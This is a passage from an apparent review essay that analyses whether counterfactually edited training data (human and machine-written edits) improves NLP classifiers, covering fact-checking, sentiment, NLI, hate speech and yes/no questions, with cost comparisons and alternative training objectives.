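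Because the models were so reliable when they agreed that something was missing, the researchers let them label new training data. When training BERT, for instance, they kept a shortened example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both found the evidence insufficient. They also added examples with an extra, distracting sentence that left the label unchanged, and others with only that sentence as evidence, labelled insufficient. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model gained, averaged over three runs:

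| Dataset | Ordinary test: BERT / RoBERTa / ALBERT | Missing evidence: BERT / RoBERTa / ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | +0.7 / +0.5 / +0.6 | +7.7 / +10.5 / +5.6 |
| HoVer | +1.1 / +0.3 / +2.6 | +16.8 / +12.3 / +9.8 |
| VitaminC | +1.3 / +0.7 / +0.4 | +14.4 / +6.7 / +8.6 |

All nine ordinary scores rose, whereas in most of the earlier experiments edited data tended to lower accuracy on the original source. But the gains are small, and the comparison adds edited data to the original training data. The larger gains are on a test set made with the same deletion program. The correct answer for about three quarters of its examples is "insufficient evidence", so a model that gives that answer more readily has an advantage, although using macro F1 limits the effect.

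The edits also reduced guessing from the claim alone. When given only the claims from this test, BERT trained on HoVer classified 36 percent of them as having enough information. After training with the edits, it did so for fewer than 1 percent.

### Variety, balance or scale?

VitaminC draws on revisions by many Wikipedia editors, none of whom were told to flip a label. They therefore had no reason to add "not", as people editing SNLI hypotheses often did. Joshi and He found that CAD stopped beating ordinary SNLI pairs at about 2,000 examples, whereas VitaminC still beat FEVER at 100,000. We would expect this pattern if varied edits help a model keep improving as examples are added, although Joshi and He tested on ordinary MNLI pairs, not adversarial ones.

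Although many editors made the real revisions in VitaminC, those revisions may cover a narrower range of facts than edits written to order. In a sample of 100 claims from the real revisions, 48 percent were about quantities, such as case counts or film ratings. In a sample from the synthetic part, only 9 percent were about quantities, and 58 percent were about entities. VitaminC's range comes partly from combining the two kinds of edits.

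The design of the pairs could explain the gains just as well. Each VitaminC claim appears with at least two labels, so a model can't predict from the claim's wording alone whether the evidence supports it. In the edited SNLI data, the wording of new hypotheses could give away the label. The same can happen with an edited film review, because the model sees no other text and the review contains the words the editor added. Thorne and Vlachos's results also suggest that balance matters, since 700 pairs were enough for a large gain on the symmetric test.

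However, VitaminC's balanced pairs did not clearly help models detect missing evidence, although Atanasova and colleagues suggest that they do. Among 200 cases in which all three models classified the evidence as sufficient after the program had deleted part of a sentence, annotators disagreed about equally often for VitaminC (49), FEVER (51) and HoVer (55).

None of these studies compared training on real revisions alone with training on an equal number of synthetic ones. That comparison would change the source of the edits while keeping the balance the same, and would show whether Wikipedia's editors contribute anything that paid annotators don't.

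Later work has mostly tried other remedies. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), describes CrossAug, which creates contrasting pairs automatically, and CLEVER, which subtracts a claim-only model's output from that of a model given both the claim and the evidence. CLEVER beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on claims without the usual cues.

Newer models still learn these shortcuts. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,008 examples from either SciFact or HealthVer, two biomedical datasets. In the SciFact data, every example labelled "not enough information" has an empty evidence field, and all three models learned to recognise that label perfectly. In HealthVer, such examples do contain evidence. When tested there, the largest model, Mistral-7B, had an F1 score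 of 20.1 for the label after training on SciFact, compared with 62.7 after training on HealthVer.

Kumar argues that the failure goes in one direction only, because models trained on HealthVer transfer well to SciFact. The overall scores don't quite show this, since training on the other dataset lowered Mistral-7B's macro F1 by similar amounts, 20.8 points on HealthVer and 19.1 on SciFact. The damage from the shortcut is clearer in the scores for the third label alone. Deleting the deciding phrase from SciFact's evidence, as Atanasova and colleagues did with other datasets, would produce examples that a model couldn't recognise by checking whether the evidence is empty, but Kumar leaves data augmentation to future work.

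## Are human edits worth what they cost?

Schuster and colleagues at first thought a symmetric training set would be too expensive to build, and cost probably limited most other edited datasets too. Size-matched comparisons don't account for cost, because an edited text and a new one count equally even if one is more expensive.

### Recorded pay and time

Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778.14 in all. In their pilot studies, workers took about 5 minutes to revise a film review and 4 minutes to revise a sentence for NLI. At those speeds, the 5,000 review revisions and 10,000 sentence revisions would have taken about 1,080 hours.

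The revisions alone come to $9,750, which leaves about $1,000 for verification. That would not pay for three separate checks of every revised pair, so a single $0.15 payment presumably covered all four revisions of a pair. The total works out to about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final data. Reviews cost more because two workers edited each one and the researchers kept only one version, which brought the editing alone to $1.33 per review revision kept. None of these figures includes the four weeks the researchers spent reading the revised reviews.

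Experts' edits took a similar amount of time. In their work on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues report 1 to 3 minutes per example for most of their ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. They also give total hours, including validation, for several of the sets. The last column below divides those hours by the number of examples:

| Contrast set | Examples | Hours | Minutes each |
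|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| MATRES (order of events) | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| DROP (arithmetic over a text) | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |

Sentence parsing was slower still, at 10 to 15 minutes per edit, because few sentences could be changed in the required way and the expert then had to annotate the grammar again. These times are manageable for a test set, which only needs a few hundred examples, but a training set needs thousands.

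The 65 cents paid for each revised sentiment review could instead pay for labelling more existing reviews. If a label costs 15 cents, the same as a verification, the price of 1,707 revisions would pay for about 7,400 labelled reviews. The out-of-domain tests compared those revisions with only about 1,700 additional originals. BERT's gains of 2 to 5 points on Amazon and Yelp therefore come from comparing training sets of the same size, and they could shrink or disappear if the sets cost the same.

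### Edited yes/no questions

In *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering* (which also appeared as *More Bang for Your Buck*), Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) account for the cost of editing when comparing edited questions with new ones. They define the cost ratio as the cost of editing a question divided by the cost of creating a new one. At a ratio of 0.5, two edits cost as much as one new question.

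Crowd workers received questions from BoolQ, each with its paragraph and correct answer, and had to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most four terms. They had to keep writing new versions until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had little confidence in the right answer to one of them. Three other people then answered each edited question, and a further round checked that it made sense without the other versions. The resulting dataset has 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, each built from one original question.

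The instruction was to reverse the answer, but not every edit does. For example, the answer to one original question, whether there will be a season 4 of *Da Vinci's Demons*, is no. Of the three human edits the paper shows, two change the answer to yes and one leaves it as no. The researchers kept such questions with whatever answer the checkers gave, so the data fits only a looser definition of CAD.

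A more serious complication is that workers looked for questions that were hard for RoBERTa, while the original questions came from ordinary Google searches. If the edited questions turn out to be good training data, their difficulty might be the reason.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large and three test sets: the original BoolQ test questions, the 339 expert edits of BoolQ from the contrast sets, and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, the only out-of-domain test. Each result is an average over five random samples of training data.

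In the first experiment, Khashabi and colleagues trained on about 3,700 questions and varied how many came from the same group, from one to four. With one per group, all the questions were unrelated, while with four they came from only 951 groups. They conclude that group size made no difference to accuracy, so an edited question was as useful for training as a new one. When they instead fixed the number of groups at 1,000 and added edits without counting their cost, accuracy rose with each addition.

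The second experiment fixed the budget at the price of 1,500 new questions and varied *r*, the cost of an edit relative to a new question. A group with one original and three edits costs as much as 1 + 3*r* new questions, so cheaper edits buy a larger training set. Khashabi and colleagues found that groups of four gave better results for the same budget when *r* was 0.6 or lower. At higher ratios, the two kinds of training set did about equally well.

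Their edits cost $0.20 each. They didn't know what a BoolQ question had cost to write, so they assumed a typical price of $0.60, which gives a cost ratio of 0.33. At that ratio, they estimate that buying edits is about 10 percent more effective on the expert edits and 5 percent more effective on MultiRC.

The $0.60 price for a new question is a weak point, since nobody was paid to write the BoolQ questions. Checking an edited question also costs about the same as checking a new one. If checking adds, say, 30 cents to both prices, the ratio of edited to new rises from 0.33 to 0.56, close to the limit.

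An appendix allows another comparison at nearly equal size, since the full BoolQ training set has 9,427 questions and the edited one has 9,727, including its originals. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy:

| Trained on | MultiRC | BoolQ test | Crowd workers' edits | Experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| Edited BoolQ | 76.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| Both | 78.8 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 |

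Training on the edited set raised accuracy on MultiRC by 6.2 points, but that is only 16 more correct answers on 260 questions. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary BoolQ questions by 7.5 points. So the paper's claim that models trained on edits keep their performance on the original task holds for its smaller experiments, or when the original questions are added back, but not for the full edited set alone. A model trained on thousands of crowd workers' edits also did slightly worse on the experts' edits than a model trained on none.

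Huang and colleagues interpret the BoolQ experiments less favourably than the researchers who ran them. They conclude that edited data performed about as well as unedited data or worse once size and cost were equal. The full-size results support either interpretation, depending on the test set.

### What $900 buys

Suppose a team has $900 and each new question costs $0.60. That buys 1,500 new questions, the budget in the second experiment. The team can spend it all on new questions, or write fewer and edit each one three times. If it already has plenty of original questions, it can also spend everything on edits.

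| Cost ratio | Price of an edit | New questions only | New questions + edits, in groups of four | Edits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $0.18 | 1,500 | 789 + 2,367 = 3,156 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | $0.36 | 1,500 | 535 + 1,605 = 2,140 | 2,500 |
| 1 | $0.60 | 1,500 | 375 + 1,125 = 1,500 | 1,500 |

At a ratio of 0.3, editing doubles the size of the training set. The BoolQ results suggest that the edits are worth the money, mainly because a model learns more from 3,156 questions than from 1,500. Their value is less clear for NLI, where Joshi and He found that accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 CAD examples.

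At a ratio of 0.6, the team gets 43 percent more questions. If editing began to help at exactly this ratio, each edit would be worth 60 percent of a new question. But in the first experiment, an edit was worth as much as a new question, so any ratio below 1 should help a little. Perhaps the gains between 0.6 and 1 were too small to detect with five samples.

At a ratio of 1, the team gets 1,500 questions either way, and the BoolQ experiments give it no reason to prefer edits. In the NLI experiments, the edited pairs strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is some reason to avoid edits.

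### Is editing any faster than writing?

The case for editing therefore depends on the ratio being well below 1. Khashabi and colleagues assumed that it was, based on prices, but Bowman and colleagues measured how long editing took and found that it saved no time.

The researchers expected editing to save time, and gave annotators a copy of the premise, or of a similar sentence, partly to reduce typing. But annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt in all five versions of the task, whether they started from an existing sentence or an empty box. In most versions a prompt produced three hypotheses, so each hypothesis took a little over a minute. At that rate, 8,500 examples would have taken between 140 and 190 hours whether people edited or wrote from scratch, even though many had more practice by the time they edited.

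Editing may have been no faster because people added a similar number of new words either way. Hypotheses written from scratch averaged about 10 words, and those edited from the premise 15 to 17. But neutral hypotheses had 4.5 words that did not come from the premise when written from scratch and 4.3 when edited, and contradictions had 4.0 and 3.3. Pre-filling the box therefore saved people from typing words they would mostly have left out anyway. They still had to read the premise and think of something it supported, contradicted or left open, which probably took most of the time.

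This is an imperfect measure of what CAD costs, because the annotators weren't making minimal edits to labelled pairs. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in a finished hypothesis may take less thought than writing a new one. But Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about 4 minutes per revised sentence, roughly three times as long as Bowman and colleagues' annotators took per hypothesis. The true ratio is unlikely to be 3, because Kaushik's workers were crowd workers in a pilot, while Bowman's were professionals who wrote three hypotheses for every premise they read. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that an edit takes only a third as long as writing a hypothesis.

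Editing may take less time relative to writing new examples when the examples are questions. Someone writing a new BoolQ question has to read a new, long paragraph, while an editor can produce several versions of a question after reading one. The same would be true of any task in which reading takes longer than writing. Nobody has timed both editing and writing on the same paragraphs, though.

Huang and colleagues see "no obvious value" in paying crowd workers for edits as training data if editing takes as long as writing new pairs. They found edited and ordinary pairs about equally useful on MNLI, so edits would be worth buying only if they cost less.

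A fairer test would give two groups of annotators the same number of hours, one to edit and one to write, and train a model on each group's examples. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, ran a similar comparison between writing and two methods in which a program created candidate sentence pairs and annotators only labelled them. Each method got the same amount of annotator time, however many examples that produced. Neither labelling method beat writing from scratch, on NLI or on other tasks. No one has tested minimal edits this way, but the result is a reason not to judge a method by its price per example.

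### Too few edits, or a poor purchase?

Defenders of CAD can argue that the NLI results are weak because cost kept the datasets too small to show a benefit. Cost certainly kept them small. Each sentence revision in the final data cost about 84 cents, including verification. With the same four revisions per original, an edited dataset the size of SNLI (570,000 pairs) would need about 456,000 revisions, which would cost about $380,000 and take about 30,000 hours of editing.

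Small datasets would hide the benefit of edits only if edits became more useful, relative to new examples, as their number grew. The opposite seems to happen in NLI. Joshi and He found that edited data had an advantage when both training sets were small but lost it as they grew. Huang and colleagues also used 8,300 examples on each side of their comparison, so the ordinary dataset was just as small.

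Human edits can be more useful than ordinary examples, even in large datasets. VitaminC still had an advantage over FEVER at 100,000 examples, at least on tests designed to catch shortcuts. Edits also beat the same number of ordinary examples for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They may still not have been worth the price, because reviews and tweets already exist and only need labels. The sexism edits cost 20 cents each, which would have been cheap compared with paying people to write new posts, but perhaps not compared with labelling existing ones.

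For NLI, the evidence supports a weaker form of the second claim. Beyond about 2,000 examples, human edits are worth buying only if they cost much less than new pairs, and the available timings suggest that they don't. For yes/no questions, whether edits are worth buying depends mostly on a price that Khashabi and colleagues had to guess.

When new texts are hard to get at any price, the experiment with 1,000 groups and free edits applies. Every additional edit helped in that experiment. A language model that could write correctly labelled edits for a fraction of a cent would also bring the cost ratio close to zero.

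## Can machine-written edits match or beat human ones?

A language model can write thousands of edits for less than a cent each, and researchers can prompt it to vary them. If human edits did little for NLI because they were too expensive or too alike, machine-written ones should do better. Several studies have trained classifiers on both kinds of edits.

### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *People Make Better Edits*. They took the human edits of sexist texts and hate speech used in the earlier studies and had three systems edit the same originals. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to make a requested kind of change, such as adding a negation, without aiming for any particular label. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, received nearly the same written instructions as the crowd workers.

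The researchers assumed that every machine edit had changed the label, because checking each one would have undone much of the saving from using a machine. The experiment therefore compares unchecked machine edits with human edits that the original teams had already checked.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on each of several training sets of equal size. One set contained only originals, four combined originals with edits from a single source, and one combined originals with edits from all four sources. In the sets with edits, the edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. The researchers tested the models on three other sexism datasets, four other hate speech datasets, and HateCheck.

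Human edits gave the best average macro F1 for hate speech, and the mixture gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to human ones, although the gap was wider for hate speech. Polyjuice's and Flan-T5's edits did poorly.

"Fairly close" may be generous for hate speech, where human and ChatGPT edits clearly didn't produce similar classifiers. Sen and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with McNemar's test, which uses only the posts that exactly one of the two gets right. Its statistic can't be larger than the difference in how many posts the two classifiers get right. For human edits against ChatGPT's, it ranged from 3,278 to 17,745 over the five runs, on roughly 70,000 posts. Accuracy therefore differed by at least about 4.7 points in every run and by at least 25 in one. The statistic doesn't show which classifier was more accurate, and accuracy can rank them differently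 from macro F1 when most posts are harmless.

### How often the label stayed the same

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each system for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14 percent of its sexism edits and 42 percent of its hate speech edits. Across all three systems, the failure rate was 57 percent for sexism and 70 percent for hate speech, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 must have averaged about 79 and 84 percent.

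Flan-T5 changed about as few words per sexist text as people did (2.6 on average, against 2.4), but people chose better words. For example, Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a sexist generalisation. ChatGPT changed far more words, about 12 per sexist text and 14 or 15 per hate speech post.

Half of the hate speech task was to make harmless posts hateful, and ChatGPT sometimes refused and explained why. The researchers filtered out replies containing a standard refusal phrase but missed others, so the training data included some refusals labelled as hate speech.

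These failures could explain much of the ranking. With ChatGPT's edits, about 21 percent of the hate speech training set would have been mislabeled, compared with 3 or 4 percent of the sexism set, which had fewer and better edits. With edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5, about 42 percent of the hate speech set and 20 percent of the sexism set would have been mislabeled.

The mixture's success with sexism doesn't fit this explanation. If the researchers drew edits in proportion to how many each source supplied, about half came from Polyjuice and Flan-T5, and more than 40 percent of the mixture's edits had the wrong label. Perhaps these errors weakened the link between gender words and sexism, though nobody has tested this. Failed edits often kept the gender word from a sexist text but were labelled "not sexist", while people and ChatGPT often removed the word.

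ChatGPT also seems to have overused some words. Sen and colleagues scored how much each edit helps a trained classifier predict its label. The five hate speech edits with the highest scores all contain "filthy", including one edited from "My neighbour is from africa". Five top-scoring examples can't show how common the word was, but the pattern resembles the crowd workers' overuse of "great" in film reviews.

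### Looser edits of film reviews

*NeuroCounterfactuals* tests whether edits work better when they don't have to be minimal. The method rewrites one sentence of a film review in three steps:

1. A program picks out the things the sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by linking its words to a database of concepts. This mostly selects nouns and leaves out words that express an opinion.
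2. The researchers choose a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on sentences with the opposite sentiment.
3. That model writes a new sentence, while a search procedure favours candidates that contain the selected nouns.

The model starts from either the first word of the original or its longest neutral opening. In one positive sentence, the writer had rented a Dreamcast to play a game and "can't wait to buy it for PS2". The new version keeps the long opening but ends with "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

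The researchers added these sentences, or sentences from the human revisions, to 8,173 original sentences, and trained RoBERTa with 30 random seeds. The table gives mean accuracy, first with all the edits and then with the same number from each source:

| Edits added | Number | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Human | 8,506 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
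| Machine, from first word | 7,264 | 78.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| Machine, from neutral opening | 4,732 | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Human | 2,203 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Machine, from first word | 2,203 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| Machine, from neutral opening | 2,203 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |

The machine edits came closer to matching the human edits than to beating them. When all the edits were used, both machine versions did better than the human edits on Yelp and Amazon, by about a point at most, but did worse on Twitter by at least 2.5 points. When the number of edits was equal, the human edits led by about 1.5 points on Twitter, and the other differences were under half a point.

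The machine edits had a clearer lead on SST-2, with 92.1 percent against 91.0 percent for an equal number of human edits. But the researchers had fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on SST-2, including its test sentences, so that result is hard to trust.

The human edits may also have been at a disadvantage. Each sentence took its label from the whole review. If the revised reviews were labeled the same way, a sentence the editor left alone would have received the new label even though its sentiment hadn't changed.

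A draw is still surprising, because the machine edits were often wrong. When the researchers checked 50 sentences from each version, only 40 percent of those written from the first word and 46 percent of those written from a neutral opening made sense and had the intended sentiment. However, the 2,203 edits are only about a fifth of the combined training set, so even if every failed edit had the wrong label, that would affect at most about 13 percent of the data.

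### Borrowing words from real reviews

*CORE* keeps the edits closer to the original but takes new wording from elsewhere. For each review, a search system looks through about 8 million sentences from other reviews for ones that express the opposite view of something similar. GPT-3 then receives the review, a list of words from the retrieved sentences, instructions based on those given to crowd workers, and four human-written examples. When a negative review called the acting "so affected", GPT-3 changed this to "so unaffected" on its own and to "so professional" with the retrieved words.

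The researchers added about 1,700 edits to the full IMDb training set, an increase of 7 percent, and trained DeBERTa, a pretrained model similar to RoBERTa. They compared *CORE* with human edits, with the same number of ordinary Amazon film reviews, and with GPT-3 edits made without retrieved words:

| Added to IMDb | Senti140 (tweets) | SST-2 | Yelp | Experts' edits of IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
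| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 edits | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

*CORE* beat human edits on all three out-of-domain sets, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, even though 41 percent of its labels were wrong. At that rate, wrong labels from the edits would make up only about 3 percent of the combined training set. Human edits did better when tested on the experts' edits, where small changes of wording decide the answer.

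The comparison between edits and ordinary reviews is much less convincing. Adding 1,700 ordinary film reviews lowered accuracy on SST-2 by more than 11 points, a very large drop for so little data. Something about the Amazon reviews or their labels may have been unusual.

The comparison with GPT-3 alone is more useful, because the same model edited the same texts with and without the retrieved words. Retrieval added about 2 points on tweets and SST-2 and made no real difference on Yelp. The researchers also added about 9,500 edits to MNLI. GPT-3 used negation about twice as often without retrieval as with it. Adding the edits made without retrieval lowered accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, from 68.2 to 64.4 percent. Adding those made with retrieval raised it to 72.6 percent instead. This is good evidence that varied edits avoid some of the harm that repetitive ones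 do, though accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs hardly changed.

*CORE* still relies on human edits for film reviews, because its search system was trained on the 1,700 human revisions. Someone starting a new task would need a similar set of examples first.

### Machine edits for NLI

The system in *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) was built without human edits. A classifier identifies the words that most affect its prediction, and the program blanks them out. T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, then writes replacements to fit a new label. During training, the researchers penalised T5 for restoring the original words when it had been given a different label. With this penalty, 69 percent of edits changed the label, up from 42 percent. The program then discards any edit that the classifier doesn't assign the new label.

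They added either machine or human edits to 20,000 SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy over six test sets, which include MNLI, several challenge sets, and human-edited SNLI pairs:

| Model | No edits | Human edits | Machine edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.4 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT-large | 67.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.1 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 |

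Machine edits led by 2 or 3 points with BERT but hardly at all with RoBERTa. Even the BERT results don't show that each machine edit was more useful. The program tried to edit all 20,000 pairs, while the human training set has only 6,664 revisions. Wen and colleagues don't say that they made the two sets equal in size.

Automation can produce more edits, though. When the researchers made ten edits per pair instead of one, BERT-base's average rose from 68.4 to 70.9 percent. This supports the idea that cost limited the benefit of human edits, at least for a weaker model.

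Filtering the edits with a classifier takes little effort, but the classifier may rely on the spurious cues that the edits are supposed to weaken. It was trained on the same SNLI pairs that contain those cues. If it treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it will accept a faulty contradiction that contains "not" and may reject a valid entailment that does.

### More recent language models

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three more recent open models edit texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. They used Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each prompt included one worked example and asked the model to find the important words, generate replacements and put them in.

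The researchers counted how often an edit changed the prediction of a multilingual BERT classifier. For English texts, the results were:

| Model | NLI pairs | Topic of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 92% |
| Gemma3-27B | 43% | 88% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 51% | 87% |

Topics seem much easier to change than inferences, and a model ten times the size did only slightly better on NLI. In the other languages, NLI rates were between 34 and 49 percent.

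These rates depend on BERT's predictions, so they don't show how often the edits had the correct label. BERT can miss a valid edit or change its prediction after an invalid one, and Wang and colleagues found that topic edits often changed the prediction without changing the true topic. Typical failures included adding "not" where it didn't produce the intended label, contradicting something left in the text, and returning the original unchanged. Unchanged copies made up 6.7 percent of the topic edits and 2.1 percent of the NLI edits.

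Training on the edits had mixed effects. The researchers trained multilingual BERT on NLI pairs in all six languages, then added each model's edits. English accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points, while Swahili accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.8. Averaged over the six languages, the gain was about 0.6 points for each of the three models. In topic classification, English gained up to 4 points and Swahili lost up to 8, but the scores move in steps of about one point, as they would with 99 test sentences, so a 4-point gain would be only four more sentences classified correctly.

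These comparisons are additive and use fairly small open models and one prompting method. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would be unsafe to assume that an edit changed the label just because the model was prompted to change it.

### Does automation remove the obstacles?

More variety helps up to a point. When *NeuroCounterfactuals* dropped the requirement to keep the original nouns, the new sentences had little in common with the originals, and accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Among the candidate edits, the closest did slightly better than the loosest on Twitter and Amazon, and about equally well on Yelp. Edits that are too free probably help less because a completely new sentence no longer balances the words it would otherwise have shared with the original.

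Increasing the number of machine-written sentences from 4,732 to 7,489 raised accuracy on the expert-edited IMDb reviews but not on Amazon reviews. For sentiment, then, the small number of human edits may not be the only reason they didn't help more.

Wrong labels matter most when edits make up much of the training data. An error rate of 41 percent apparently did little harm in *CORE* because its edits were a small addition to a large dataset. A similar error rate in ChatGPT's hate speech edits, which made up half of the training set, was probably much more damaging. A fairer comparison of machine and human edits would involve checking both kinds and training on equal numbers of valid ones.

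Checking the edits would also shrink ChatGPT's price advantage. Sen and colleagues spent $162.22 on ChatGPT to edit about 13,500 originals three times each and label more than 100,000 test posts. Each edit therefore cost less than half a cent, compared with the 20 cents that Samory and colleagues paid for a human edit of a sexist text. But if a person checked each edit for 15 cents, the rate in Kaushik and colleagues' project, and discarded the failures, a valid ChatGPT edit would cost about 18 cents for sexism and 27 cents for hate speech. A human edit checked at the same rate would cost about 36 cents.

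Machine edits save the most work when someone would otherwise have to write a new example, as with NLI pairs. With reviews and tweets, checking an edit takes about as much work as labelling another existing text, so even an edit that takes no work to produce is worth having only if a classifier learns more from it than from the other text.

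## Do other training objectives get more out of the same edited pairs?

Ordinary training shuffles the original and revised texts together and scores each one separately, so the classifier gets no information about which revision came from which original. If losing that information explains the weak results, a different training objective could improve them without new edits. An objective, or loss, is the quantity that training tries to reduce. It is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

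### Pointing the gradient along the edit

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a second loss that uses the pairs. An encoder first turns each text into a vector. At the original's vector *x*ᵢ, the gradient *g*ᵢ is the direction in which a small change raises the model's output fastest. The revision's vector *x*ⱼ supplies a direction that should change the label, *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ. The new loss depends on the angle between the two directions:

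L_GS = 1 − *g*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖)

L_GS is 0 when the gradient and the edit point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. This version is for a negative original, where the edit should raise the output. For a positive original, the difference has to be reversed. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times L_GS, where λ is a weight the researchers choose. The justification is that, for two nearby texts, the output changes by about *g*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), which is largest when the gradient points along the edit.

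Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 3 for the opinion words an editor changed, 1 for "tedious" and 1 for "horror", and the editor left the last two alone. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the edit is 3/√11, or 0.90, so the loss is 0.10. The loss reaches zero only if the weights for "tedious" and "horror" both fall to zero, so in a linear model this method makes the problem of incomplete edits worse. A neural network can have a different gradient at each text, which reduces the effect, but each target still covers only what one editor changed.

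Teney and colleagues tested the method on the human-edited film reviews and SNLI pairs, using simple networks. The table gives accuracy on data from other sources:

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| CAD, ordinary loss | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| CAD, gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| CAD, gradient supervision with random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

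Gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.3 points for sentiment. Teney and colleagues also plot results for sentiment classifiers trained on an equal number of original reviews, and these did worse.

The NLI result is only weak evidence for gradient supervision. It gained 4.4 points over the ordinary loss, but it gained 3.3 even when texts were paired at random, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which texts belonged together. The final score was less than a point above training on originals alone. The study gives no measure of spread, and its NLI models performed poorly. The model trained only on originals scored 42.0 percent on original SNLI pairs and 59.0 percent on edited ones, the opposite of the usual pattern, so those two columns may have been swapped.

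### Treating originals and revisions as two environments

*Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ECF (extracting more complete causal features), a method designed to recover causal features that editors left unchanged. It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss.

One penalty comes from invariant risk minimisation, a technique that looks for features with the same relation to the label in several "environments". Here the originals are one environment and the revisions are the other. The method multiplies the model's output by a dummy number ω, fixed at 1, and measures how much the loss in each environment would change if ω moved:

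L_IRM = Σₑ ‖∇_ω Rₑ(ω · M)‖², at ω = 1

M is the model and Rₑ is its prediction loss in environment *e*. If a feature improves predictions on the originals but worsens them on the revisions, the best scale for the output differs between the two sets, and the penalty grows.

The other penalty splits each text's internal representation into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't. It then penalises differences in the second part between an original and its revision. Fan and colleagues use the second part as a stand-in for spurious features, which should be the same in both texts.

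It isn't clear why this should recover anything. When an edit leaves "tedious" in place, the word's link to the label reverses between originals and revisions, just as it does for "horror", so the search for invariant features should reject both.

The longer journal version, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, offers a further argument, based on mixing a classifier trained on originals with one trained on CAD. Suppose the edited causal features, the unedited causal features and the spurious features are equally strong. The table gives the weights for each group, and the cosine of the angle to the ideal classifier, which is 1 for a perfect match:

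| Classifier | Edited causal | Unedited causal | Spurious | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on originals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Trained on CAD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Half of each | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.87 |

The mixture is better than either classifier alone, so the originals contain something worth keeping. But the mixture restores "horror" at the same rate as "tedious". ECF doesn't compute this mixture, so the calculation can't show what ECF learns.

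In the journal version, ECF raised BERT's average out-of-domain accuracy on sentiment from 88.4 to 90.1 percent and RoBERTa's from 91.6 to 93.0. On MNLI, it raised BERT's from 63.5 to 64.7 and RoBERTa's from 71.0 to 72.7. Neither version reports any spread between runs. The conference version has the same ECF score for BERT on sentiment but gives 89.0 percent for plain training, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 1.1. The plain-training scores differ more on SST-2, at 86.9 percent in one version and 84.7 in the other. ECF's 84.9 percent is 2 points below the first and 0.2 points above the second.

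### Comparing each text with the whole batch

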